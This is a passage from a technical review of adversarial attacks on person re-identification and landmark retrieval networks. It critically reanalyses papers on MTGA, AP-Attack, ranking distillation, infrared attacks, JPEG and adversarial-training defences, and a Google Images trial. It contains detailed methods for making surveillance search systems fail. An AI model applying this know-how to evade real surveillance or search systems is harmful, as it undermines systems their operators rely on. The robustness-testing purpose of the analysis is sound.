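1. Draw two different surrogates and two different datasets. One model and dataset serve for training, and the others play the unknown target.
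2. Perturb the training images, compute the loss on the training model, and let a copy of the generator take one gradient step.
3. Use the updated copy to perturb the target's images, and compute the loss on the target model.

After five simulated attacks, MTGA updates the original generator to reduce the average loss from step 3. If θ stands for the generator's weights, the copy's weights are

θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(θ)

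and MTGA minimises L_target(θ′) with respect to θ. For a small step size η, this loss is approximately

L_target(θ) − η · ∇L_train(θ) · ∇L_target(θ)

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in the same direction, so minimising the expression favours weights at which improving the attack on one model also improves it on another. But MTGA sets η to 0.0001, which could make this second term very small and leave only ordinary training on a changing set of models and images.

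Both steps use a feature-pushing loss with Euclidean distance, plus a term that trains the generator to fool a discriminator. The objective is surprisingly simple for a method that tops the comparison tables.

Two further operations make the simulated target less predictable. The first is random erasing. MTGA divides the image into 16 × 16 pixel squares and, with a probability of 0.8, sets the perturbation to zero in 20% of them, or about 26 of the 128 squares in a 256 × 128 pixel crop. Bian and colleagues reason that different networks rely on different parts of the body, so a generator that concentrates its noise on the region one surrogate uses will do badly whenever that region is erased.

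The other operation, which they call NorMix, imitates a target trained on different data. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. Both numbers come from the training images, so they carry information about the dataset. NorMix blends the target's stored values with values that the same network produces on another dataset:

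μ = λ·μ_target + (1 − λ)·μ_train

σ = λ·σ_target + (1 − λ)·σ_train

MTGA draws a new blending weight λ each time from a distribution centred on 0.5. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the target's own training images, but 3 and 2 on the other dataset. With λ = 0.5, the blended mean is 2.5 and the blended standard deviation is 1.5. A feature value of 4 then becomes 1 after normalisation, where the unmodified network would give 2, so the embedding changes even though the network's weights stay the same.

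NorMix takes less computation than training more surrogates, but it is probably only a partial substitute. All three surrogates were trained on DukeMTMC, so when the other dataset is also DukeMTMC, the two sets of values should be nearly the same and blending them should change little. NorMix may also have little effect when the transformer is the target, because standard vision transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which stores no statistics from the training data.

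### How much comes from models and data

Bian and colleagues added MTGA's parts one at a time and tested each version on Market-1501 against the eight unseen models trained on that dataset. They also report results for MTGA*, which they trained on all three surrogates and datasets without simulated attacks.

| Version | Average mAP | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.7% | – |
| One surrogate, one dataset | 45.8% | 40.2% |
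| MTGA* (three of each, ordinary training) | 27.6% | 64.0% |
| Three of each, simulated attacks | 27.2% | 64.5% |
| With random erasing | 25.5% | 66.7% |
| With NorMix as well (full MTGA) | 23.3% | 69.6% |

The paper attributes the increase from 40.2% to 64.5% to the simulated attacks, but that step also adds two surrogates and two datasets, and MTGA* reaches 64.0% without any simulation. The paper doesn't specify whether MTGA* uses erasing and mixing. If it uses neither, the simulation contributes 0.5 points. If it uses both, the fair comparison is with the full method, which scores 5.6 points higher than MTGA*. In either case, most of the improvement over the one-surrogate version comes from the extra models and images.

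The competitors benefit too. Given the same three surrogates and datasets, the mean drop rate in this test rises from 43.8% to 59.1% for the mis-ranking generator, from 48.1% to 62.0% for MUAP and from 22.3% to 46.9% for MetaAttack. This greatly reduces MTGA's lead:

| What changes at test time | MTGA | Best earlier attack, one surrogate | Best earlier attack, same resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 88.2% | 73.1% | 85.2% |
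| Architecture and target's training data | 59.7% | 50.2% | 54.4% |
| Architecture, training data and queries | 69.6% | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| The same, with queries unfamiliar to the target | 51.3% | 40.0% | 43.7% |

When the model and the dataset both change, MTGA leads the single-surrogate attacks by 20 points and attacks with equal resources by 7.6. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 20.0 and its introduction gives 21.5, which is the gap to MUAP, the best of the earlier re-ID attacks.) MTGA's score is enough for judging how vulnerable a system is to a well-equipped attacker, but the 7.6-point lead, or the 3.0-point lead when only the architecture changes, is a better guide to whether the method itself is better.

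In one test, the extra surrogates don't help. On the IDE model trained on Market-1501, MTGA reduces mAP to 10.8%, but GAP, LTP, PDCL-Attack and MetaAttack, which train on the IDE surrogate alone, all reduce it further. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may do better to train only on a surrogate with that architecture.

Bian and colleagues also compared MTGA with CWA, AdaEA and NTKL, three classification attacks that combine several surrogates. For this test, they retrained MTGA without its extra datasets and gave every method the same three surrogates. On average, the unseen models correctly classified about 54% of the perturbed DukeMTMC training images under each of the three attacks, and 26% under MTGA. This large gap can't be attributed to the simulated attacks alone because the methods differ in other ways. The test also measured classification of training images rather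 than retrieval.

### Pushing against mis-ranking

MTGA* also allows a better comparison of objectives than the table of eight attacks. MTGA bases its generator and discriminator on those of the mis-ranking attack, so when the models and data are the same, the main remaining difference is the loss. The figures are mean drop rates for the versions trained on three surrogates and three datasets.

| What changes at test time | Feature-pushing (MTGA*) | Mis-ranking |
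|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Architecture and target's training data | 55.1% | 52.3% |
| Queries and target's training data | 62.5% | 56.1% |
| The same, with queries unfamiliar to the target | 40.3% | 36.2% |
| Architecture, queries and target's training data | 64.0% | 59.1% |
| The same, with queries unfamiliar to the target | 46.8% | 43.7% |

Feature-pushing is ahead every time, by 0.3 to 6.4 points. With a single surrogate, however, the mis-ranking generator is ahead in the only setting with results for both, where architecture, queries and training data all change. Its mean drop rate there is 43.8%, compared with 40.2% for plain feature-pushing.

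The better objective depends on what else the attacker has. In this setting, the differences of 4 to 5 points are small next to the 15 to 24 points gained from the extra models and data. A possible reason is that the surrogate's ordering of images is partly an accident of that network. A loss that follows this ordering closely may fit the attack to something another network doesn't share, whereas a push only requires the features to change. Nobody seems to have tested this.

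The comparison still does not fully isolate the effect of the ranking loss, because Wang and colleagues' full objective has other terms. Its perceptual term may weaken the mis-ranking generator's attack somewhat, and the perturbed images are slightly closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.951 compared with 0.935 for the full MTGA. Testing the loss alone would require replacing only the ranking term with a feature-pushing term.

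For a robustness test, I would therefore put the available effort into varied surrogates before refining the loss.

### AP-Attack and the language model's help

AP-Attack (Bian et al., ICCV 2025) also targets features that many networks share, but it does so through pedestrian attributes. It uses CLIP to describe each pedestrian's upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and anything carried. All re-ID networks must rely on such attributes to some extent, so disrupting the description should also disrupt the embedding in a network the attacker has never seen.

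Re-ID datasets have no captions, so the attack must first generate the descriptions. Five small networks, one for each attribute, convert CLIP's image features into "pseudo-words", vectors that stand in for words in CLIP's text input. Each pseudo-word fills a slot in a fixed sentence. Training adjusts the five networks, but not CLIP, until CLIP matches the completed sentence to pictures of the right person.

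The attack then trains a generator to alter these pseudo-words. For each attribute, let s be the pseudo-word for the clean image, s′ the one for the perturbed image and s_far the least similar one among the other images in the batch. The loss is

max( 0, ‖s′ − s_far‖ − ‖s′ − s‖ + margin )

It moves a person's "red jacket" away from its original meaning and towards whatever jacket in the batch resembles it least. A sixth term of the same form acts on the surrogate's embedding. Much like the furthest-negative attack, the objective pushes away from the clean image and pulls towards a distant one.

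Bian and colleagues report that AP-Attack has a mean drop rate of 72.4% when architecture and dataset both change, 22.9 points more than PDCL-Attack, the best of their baselines. AP-Attack and all the baselines use IDE as the surrogate and train only on DukeMTMC images. AP-Attack's generator also learns from the gradients of a second network, its version of CLIP, which is a CLIP-ReID transformer already trained for re-ID on DukeMTMC.

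Their ablation shows how much this second network matters by adding one kind of CLIP loss to the IDE loss in each of the last three rows.

| Loss | Average mAP | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDE features only | 45.8% | 40.3% |
| With CLIP image features | 27.9% | 63.6% |
| With one description of the whole image | 25.9% | 66.2% |
| With five attribute descriptions | 21.2% | 72.4% |

Attacking the image features of the second network adds 23 points, which alone would beat PDCL-Attack by 14 points. Replacing the image features with attribute descriptions adds another 9. The language part seems to help, but most of the gain over the one-surrogate version again comes from having another model. AP-Attack gets a similar gain without any new dataset, which also suggests that models matter more than images in MTGA's results.

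(The average mAP of 45.8% in the top row is exactly what MTGA's one-surrogate version left, although the loss is different. The training time, four hours, is also the same. Either the change from a pure push to a push and pull made no difference at all, or the two papers share a single run.)

AP-Attack doesn't include MTGA among its baselines, but comparing the two attacks is reasonable because both papers report the same clean scores and the same results for the baselines they share. The table gives mAP, which in the top two rows is averaged over the eight unseen models.

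| Target | Clean | MTGA | AP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures | 65.0% | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| New architectures and dataset | 76.7% | 23.3% | 21.2% |
| IDE, trained on Market-1501 | 75.5% | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| PASS, trained on Market-1501 | 92.2% | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| CLIP-ReID, trained on Market-1501 | 89.6% | 46.8% | 32.7% |

AP-Attack outperforms MTGA in every row, but its lead in mean drop rate falls from 22.9 points to 2.8 when both the architecture and the dataset change. It also trains faster, taking 5.2 hours compared with 11.2. The gap is largest on CLIP-ReID, as expected, because AP-Attack was trained against a CLIP-ReID model from another dataset, while MTGA was not trained against that kind of model.

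The 2.8-point lead is also smaller than the 3.2-point spread between sentence templates. Bian and colleagues tried six templates, and the mean drop rate ranged from 69.2% to 72.4%. The published attack uses the best of the six, apparently chosen on the same black-box test behind the headline result. The average over the templates is 70.6%, only one point above MTGA.

The number of attributes matters more. With only upper and lower clothing, the mean drop rate is 60.8%, below the 63.6% for plain CLIP image features. The drop rate rises as the attack adds hairstyle, shoes and carried objects. The advantage of text over images therefore depends on a fairly complete description, which works for pedestrians because they all have the same few attributes. Landmarks would need a different list, and it is not obvious which attributes a cathedral and a bridge share.

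AP-Attack is less effective against people in clothes with a distinctive texture. In the failures that Bian and colleagues show, the wrong results have the same pattern as the query but a different colour. They also added their own photographs of 50 pedestrians to Market-1501. On this data, AP-Attack lowered mAP from 74.7% to 32.4%, a relative drop of 57%. The target appears to be the BOT model, whose mAP drops by 74% on the ordinary Market-1501 queries. Fifty people are too few to show how much of the difference is due to the new scenes, but the result suggests that benchmark figures can overstate how well an attack works.

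Successors from 2026 are hard to find. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) also attacks re-ID, but it doesn't continue this line of work because its attacks include impersonation, which means making the system mistake one person for a specific other.

### Learning a surrogate from the target's rankings

An attacker can build a surrogate that resembles the target instead of collecting varied surrogates. Li and colleagues do this with ranking distillation, which needs the target's ranked lists but not its weights. This requires more access than a pure transfer attack, because the attacker must query the target and read the results before crafting anything.

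The attacker sends clean queries to the target and records the order of the results. A full list is too long to learn from directly, so the method cuts it into bins by rank and draws one image from each. It then trains a substitute network to put the drawn images in the same order, by minimising

Σ w · max( 0, d(q, r_high) − d(q, r_low) + β )

where q is the query's embedding in the substitute, r_high is any image that the target ranked above r_low, d is the distance and β is a margin. The weight w is larger for images near the top. (The printed formula seems to have the two images the wrong way round, which would teach the substitute a reversed ranking.) Once the substitute has the overall order, a second stage repeats the training on the top results only, with a lower learning rate and a smaller margin. The attacker then crafts a universal pattern on the substitute in the usual way.

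The table compares this pattern with patterns from other sources, by mean drop rate on two landmark models.

| Source of the pattern | AlexNet, GeM | VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark models with other backbones (average) | 15% | 16% |
| Same backbone, trained on ImageNet only | 32.98% | 28.85% |
| Same backbone, distilled from rankings | 39.72% | 44.68% |
| The target itself | 56.88% | 63.72% |

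Attacks built with the distilled substitutes do about 70% as much damage as white-box attacks on both models. But learning from the rankings improves on a publicly available ImageNet network by only 7 points on AlexNet and 16 on VGG-16.

Both substitutes have the same backbone as their target. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, and they warn that distillation into a different one may not work. They don't say how many queries the distillation took, which matters for a service that limits or charges for searches. To find out how much the rankings help an attacker who doesn't know the backbone, a tester could distil a VGG-16 target into a ResNet101 and compare the result with the 22% that an ordinary ResNet101 pattern achieves.

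## Other sensors, defended models and a public search engine

In most of the tests so far, an undefended network compares one colour photograph with others. Deployed systems may also use infrared cameras, compress or resize a picture before embedding it, or run a network trained on perturbed images. Only a few experiments cover these cases.

### Infrared images and written descriptions

At night, a system may have to match an infrared picture of a person with colour photographs from the daytime. Re-ID networks for this task map both kinds of image into one embedding space. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* reports mean drop rates for four types of search, with a budget of 8:

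| Query | Gallery | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visible light | Visible light | 55.9% |
| Visible light | Infrared | 24.4% |
| Infrared | Visible light | 49.0% |
| Images from several sensors | Images from several sensors | 62.7% |

The first row shows the drop from 76.7% to 33.8% for the eight Market-1501 models mentioned earlier. In the last row, the network combines several images of each person into one embedding.

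A perturbation can work on another kind of image only if that image can represent it. Infrared images are usually grey, with the same value in all three colour channels. If a pattern adds 8 to red and subtracts 8 from blue, the standard conversion to grey, which weights red by 0.299 and blue by 0.114, leaves a change of only 1.5 units. A pattern that adds 8 to all three channels still adds 8 after conversion.

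The target model must also use some of the same features for visible and infrared images. Clothing colour can't help match one to the other, so the model has to rely on cues such as outline, build and pose. A perturbation that mainly disrupts colour features will do little harm to this matching.

The Modality Unified Attack uses a surrogate with a separate subnetwork for each sensor to look for features the sensors share. During training, it deliberately feeds images to the wrong subnetwork, which favours perturbations that work on both subnetworks. Gong and colleagues' Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy attack (2024) instead updates a single universal pattern with gradients from visible and infrared images.

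The multi-sensor targets may lose the most because they resemble the surrogate most closely. Infrared queries against a visible gallery lose twice as much as visible queries against an infrared gallery, and the reason is less clear. The rates alone can't explain this difference, because they also depend on how well each search worked before the attack.

Text-to-image re-ID searches a gallery of photographs with a written description. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *R^2TUA*, train a network to perturb a picture so that the system matches it to a given false description. They claim that the attack transfers to black-box models and outperforms all related attacks. But the query is text, so the perturbed picture would normally be in the gallery, and the result isn't direct evidence about adversarial queries.

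R²TUA's smooth alternative to clipping could also help query attacks. Ordinary clipping gives a zero gradient for any pixel whose change exceeds the budget, so a generator can't learn from that pixel. The smooth function still limits the change but keeps a usable gradient.

Hiding part of the person in the query offers little protection. Bian and colleagues tested attacks on a version of DukeMTMC in which objects block part of every query. AP-Attack lowered the average mAP of unseen models from 40.8% to 7.8%, a relative drop of 81%, compared with 89% on ordinary DukeMTMC queries. The mis-ranking generator lowered it to 10.5%, a relative drop of 74%, about the same as on ordinary queries.

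### Compression and resizing by the receiving system

A system that compresses or resizes incoming pictures may remove part of a perturbation without anyone having planned a defence. In their MTGA experiments, Bian and colleagues tested transferred queries against JPEG compression and randomisation, which in its best-known form resizes a picture to a random size and pads it. They also tested an adversarially trained model. The budget was 8. The table gives mAP on Market-1501, with their earlier result for the undefended BOT model for comparison:

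| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| MetaAttack | 26.3% | 57.9% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| MUAP | 42.9% | 57.4% | 48.5% | 53.6% |
| Mis-ranking generator | 46.3% | 51.2% | 43.3% | 56.1% |
| MTGA | 24.3% | 31.8% | 26.3% | 40.3% |

(The paper gives the average clean score of the three defended systems as 80.0%, but the scores average 79.3%. This lowers MTGA's mean drop rate slightly, from 59.0% to 58.7%.)

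How much each defence helps depends on the attack. JPEG compression restores 32 points of mAP against MetaAttack and 15 against MUAP, but only 5 to 8 against the two generators. Randomisation restores 42 points against MetaAttack and almost nothing against MTGA, and it lowers mAP by 3 points against the mis-ranking generator.

MetaAttack and MUAP each add one fixed pattern to every query. These patterns may depend on fine detail or exact alignment, which compression and resizing disturb. This can't be the whole explanation, because randomisation hardly affects MUAP. MUAP's smoothness term may help it survive resizing, but then it is odd that JPEG weakens it more.

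Compression and randomisation reduce clean accuracy by only 1.6 and 0.8 points, respectively, but they are weak protection against an attacker who expects them. The attacks in the table did not account for these operations, but an attacker can include them when crafting the perturbation, as Li and colleagues did with random resizing.

Two similar operations do much worse against white-box attacks. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* includes bit squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A ResNet-50 with both has a clean mAP of 77.22% on Market-1501. At a budget of 8, the self-metric attack reduces mAP to 6.98% and the furthest-negative attack reduces it to 1.33%.

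The "compression rate of 60%" in the MTGA test is also ambiguous, because it could mean a JPEG quality setting of 60 or a file-size reduction. A tester should report the quality setting and the software, and measure the clean score after compression, as Bian and colleagues did.

### Adversarial training under white-box attack

The dual-invariant defence, from a 2026 conference paper, combines adversarial training, which changes the network itself, with several additions. A diffusion model first generates extra pictures of people who have few training images or appear mostly on one camera. The network then trains on both clean images and images perturbed with the furthest-negative attack.

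The defence varies the strength of these perturbations. If x is a clean image and x̂ its perturbed version, the training image is

x + 1.5 · (1 − ω) · (x̂ − x)

where ω is a random number between 0.3 and 0.8. The attack has a budget of 5, so the largest allowed change to a pixel ranges from 1.5 to 5.25 units, with an average of about 3.4. The tests use budgets of 8 and 10, well beyond what the network saw in training.

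A discriminator learns to distinguish the embeddings of clean images from those of perturbed images, and the network learns to make them harder to distinguish. The last addition is a meta-learning step much like MTGA's, but it trains the defended network and uses two parts of the same batch.

These are white-box mAP scores for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, with a budget of 8 and 16 steps:

| Training | Clean | Self-metric | Metric attack | Furthest-negative |
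|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.49% | 0.27% | 1.25% | 0.20% |
| Adversarial, published result | 69.69% | 22.85% | 17.97% | 8.57% |
| DAS, an earlier defence | 69.79% | 32.14% | 22.33% | 12.70% |
| Adversarial, rerun | 67.20% | 45.38% | 33.97% | 28.38% |
| Dual-invariant | 68.50% | 50.13% | 37.61% | 31.99% |

Under the furthest-negative attack, the new defence keeps 19 points more mAP than DAS, but its new components contribute only 3.6 of those points. The "rerun" row is the same paper's own version of adversarial training with the furthest-negative attack, and it reaches 28.38% without those components.

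Even changing the batch size from 32 to 256 has a larger effect than that, lowering the rerun baseline's score under the same attack from 30.72% to 23.12%. The paper also reports the best of three runs for each experiment, which makes small differences even harder to interpret.

### What the defence costs

Defending a network lowers its accuracy even when nobody attacks it. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense* reports accuracy without an attack for ResNet-50 and APNet, a re-ID network with attention, on four datasets. The table shows mAP before and after the defence.

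| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Defended | Loss | APNet | Defended | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 78.49% | 68.50% | 13% | 78.52% | 73.26% | 7% |
| DukeMTMC | 68.83% | 55.29% | 20% | 67.84% | 60.41% | 11% |
| CUHK03 | 42.98% | 23.99% | 44% | 35.14% | 27.77% | 21% |
| MSMT17 | 48.10% | 23.38% | 51% | 31.92% | 20.60% | 35% |

The loss is tolerable on Market-1501, the dataset usually used to present results, but on MSMT17 the defended ResNet-50 keeps less than half of its original score, and its rank-1 accuracy falls from 76.63% to 49.78%. An operator with many cameras and varied scenes might reasonably decide that this is too large a loss.

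The drop rate under attack is measured from the defended network's lower clean score, so reporting that rate alone would hide the loss in clean performance. A fair comparison also needs the ordinary network's clean score.

Training takes longer too. On Market-1501, one pass through the data takes 546 seconds for the defended ResNet-50, 329 for the adversarial-training baseline and 21 for ordinary training.

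### A cross-dataset test without a transferred attack

The paper also has a "cross-dataset" table, in which each model is trained on one dataset and tested on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | Training | Clean mAP | Self-metric | Furthest-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | Ordinary | 15.08% | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | Adversarial, rerun | 16.51% | 10.77% | 4.47% |
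| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | Dual-invariant | 19.07% | 13.02% | 6.17% |
| DukeMTMC | Market-1501 | Ordinary | 25.18% | 0.76% | 0.31% |
| DukeMTMC | Market-1501 | Adversarial, rerun | 19.54% | 13.32% | 6.27% |
| DukeMTMC | Market-1501 | Dual-invariant | 21.87% | 14.16% | 7.87% |

The table lists no surrogate model, and the near-zero scores for models with ordinary training look like white-box results. The experiment changes the data that the defended model has to handle, so it tests whether the defence transfers, not whether the attack does.

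The defense's protection carries over only in part to an unfamiliar dataset. When training and test data come from the same dataset, the furthest-negative attack removes 53% of the defended model's mAP for both Market-1501 and DukeMTMC. On the unfamiliar dataset, it removes 68% of the Market-1501 model's mAP and 64% of the DukeMTMC model's. Scores without an attack were already so low that few of these systems would be useful.

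### Transferred attacks on the defended model

The paper tests transferred attacks only in its supplement. It perturbs the queries using six undefended surrogates, including a vision transformer, again with a budget of 8. On Market-1501, the defended ResNet's mAP falls from 68.50% on clean queries to between 62.55% and 67.33%, a relative drop of no more than 9% for any combination of surrogate and attack.

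The table has no undefended target, so it doesn't show how much of this apparently strong protection comes from the defence. The attacks optimise each query for one surrogate and include nothing to improve transfer, so they might have done little damage to an ordinary network too. Testing the same saved queries on an undefended ResNet-50 would provide the missing comparison.

The results of Bian and colleagues suggest that the damage to a defended model depends heavily on the attack. Their adversarially trained target lost 4% of its mAP to MetaAttack, 19% to the mis-ranking generator and 42% to MTGA. Its clean mAP of 69.6% almost matches the published adversarial-training result of 69.69%, and both sources credit the defence to Bouniot and colleagues, so the two models are probably very similar. The white-box furthest-negative attack removes 88% of that score at the same budget.

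Adversarial training therefore seems to weaken transferred attacks, though not enough to make them harmless. MTGA used three surrogate models, while the competing attacks in this test appear to have used one, so its lead may again come partly from the extra models.

The supplement also gives some evidence that transformer-made queries can harm convolutional networks. Of the six surrogates, the vision transformer does the most damage to the defended ResNet. Its furthest-negative queries remove 8.5% of the mAP, while those from an ordinary ResNet-50 remove 4.0%. This order might not hold for undefended convolutional networks.

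### The Google Images trial

Li and colleagues also tried their universal pattern on Google Images, using 100 random pictures from Oxford5k and Paris6k. When they searched with the perturbed copy of each picture, 62.85% of the results for the clean version no longer appeared.

They couldn't compute mAP because nobody has labelled which images in Google's index are correct matches. The absent rate needs no labels, but it doesn't measure whether the results are correct. If a clean photograph of a cathedral returns ten other photographs of it, and the perturbed copy returns ten new photographs of the same cathedral, the absent rate is 100% even though every result is correct. Conversely, moving the correct results to the bottom of the list lowers average precision but leaves the absent rate at zero.

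The 62.85% figure is therefore only coincidentally similar to the drop rates of the same attack on Oxford and Paris. The landmark patterns removed only 16% of the score on average on models with a different backbone from the surrogate, and the attackers did not know Google's network.

The absent rate is especially hard to interpret for a large index, which may hold thousands of photographs of a famous building, many of them about equally close to the query. Even a harmless change to the query could then replace much of the list. Testing random noise at the same budget would measure this effect. If noise alone removed 10% of the clean results, most of the 62.85% would be due to the learned pattern, but if it removed 55%, the pattern would add little.

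Li and colleagues report no such control for this trial. Their control with a randomly initialised network covers only the benchmark models. They also don't report how much the results change when the same clean picture is submitted twice, or how many results they compared for each query. It can't have been ten for every query, because a percentage of 1,000 results would have at most one decimal place. The perturbation budget is missing here too.

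The paper's examples show Google returning entirely different pictures after the attack, and in one case its suggested keyword changed from "monochrome" to "tree". The pattern clearly affected some searches, but it is unknown how many became useless, and the service may respond differently today.

### New photographs in a benchmark gallery

Bian and colleagues do report mAP for the trial of AP-Attack on photographs of 50 new pedestrians, mentioned earlier (74.7% before the attack and 32.4% after), but they didn't test a system in use. They call the trial a simulation and say that privacy and legal concerns ruled out real surveillance systems.

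The clean score is well below the 85.4% that BOT, the apparent target, reaches on ordinary Market-1501 queries, so it probably covers mainly the 50 new people. The trial has no random-noise control. Noise seems less likely to explain a 42-point fall than to explain a change in search results, but new photographs may be more sensitive to noise than benchmark crops.

Bian and colleagues also measured the generator's speed at 8.9 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics card and 90.3 on a laptop processor, which they consider fast enough for surveillance video at 10 to 30 frames per second. The laptop processor can handle only about 11 frames per second, so keeping up with 30 would require the graphics card. The attacker would also need to alter the digital images before the re-ID network receives them, and the trial did not test whether that is possible in a real system.
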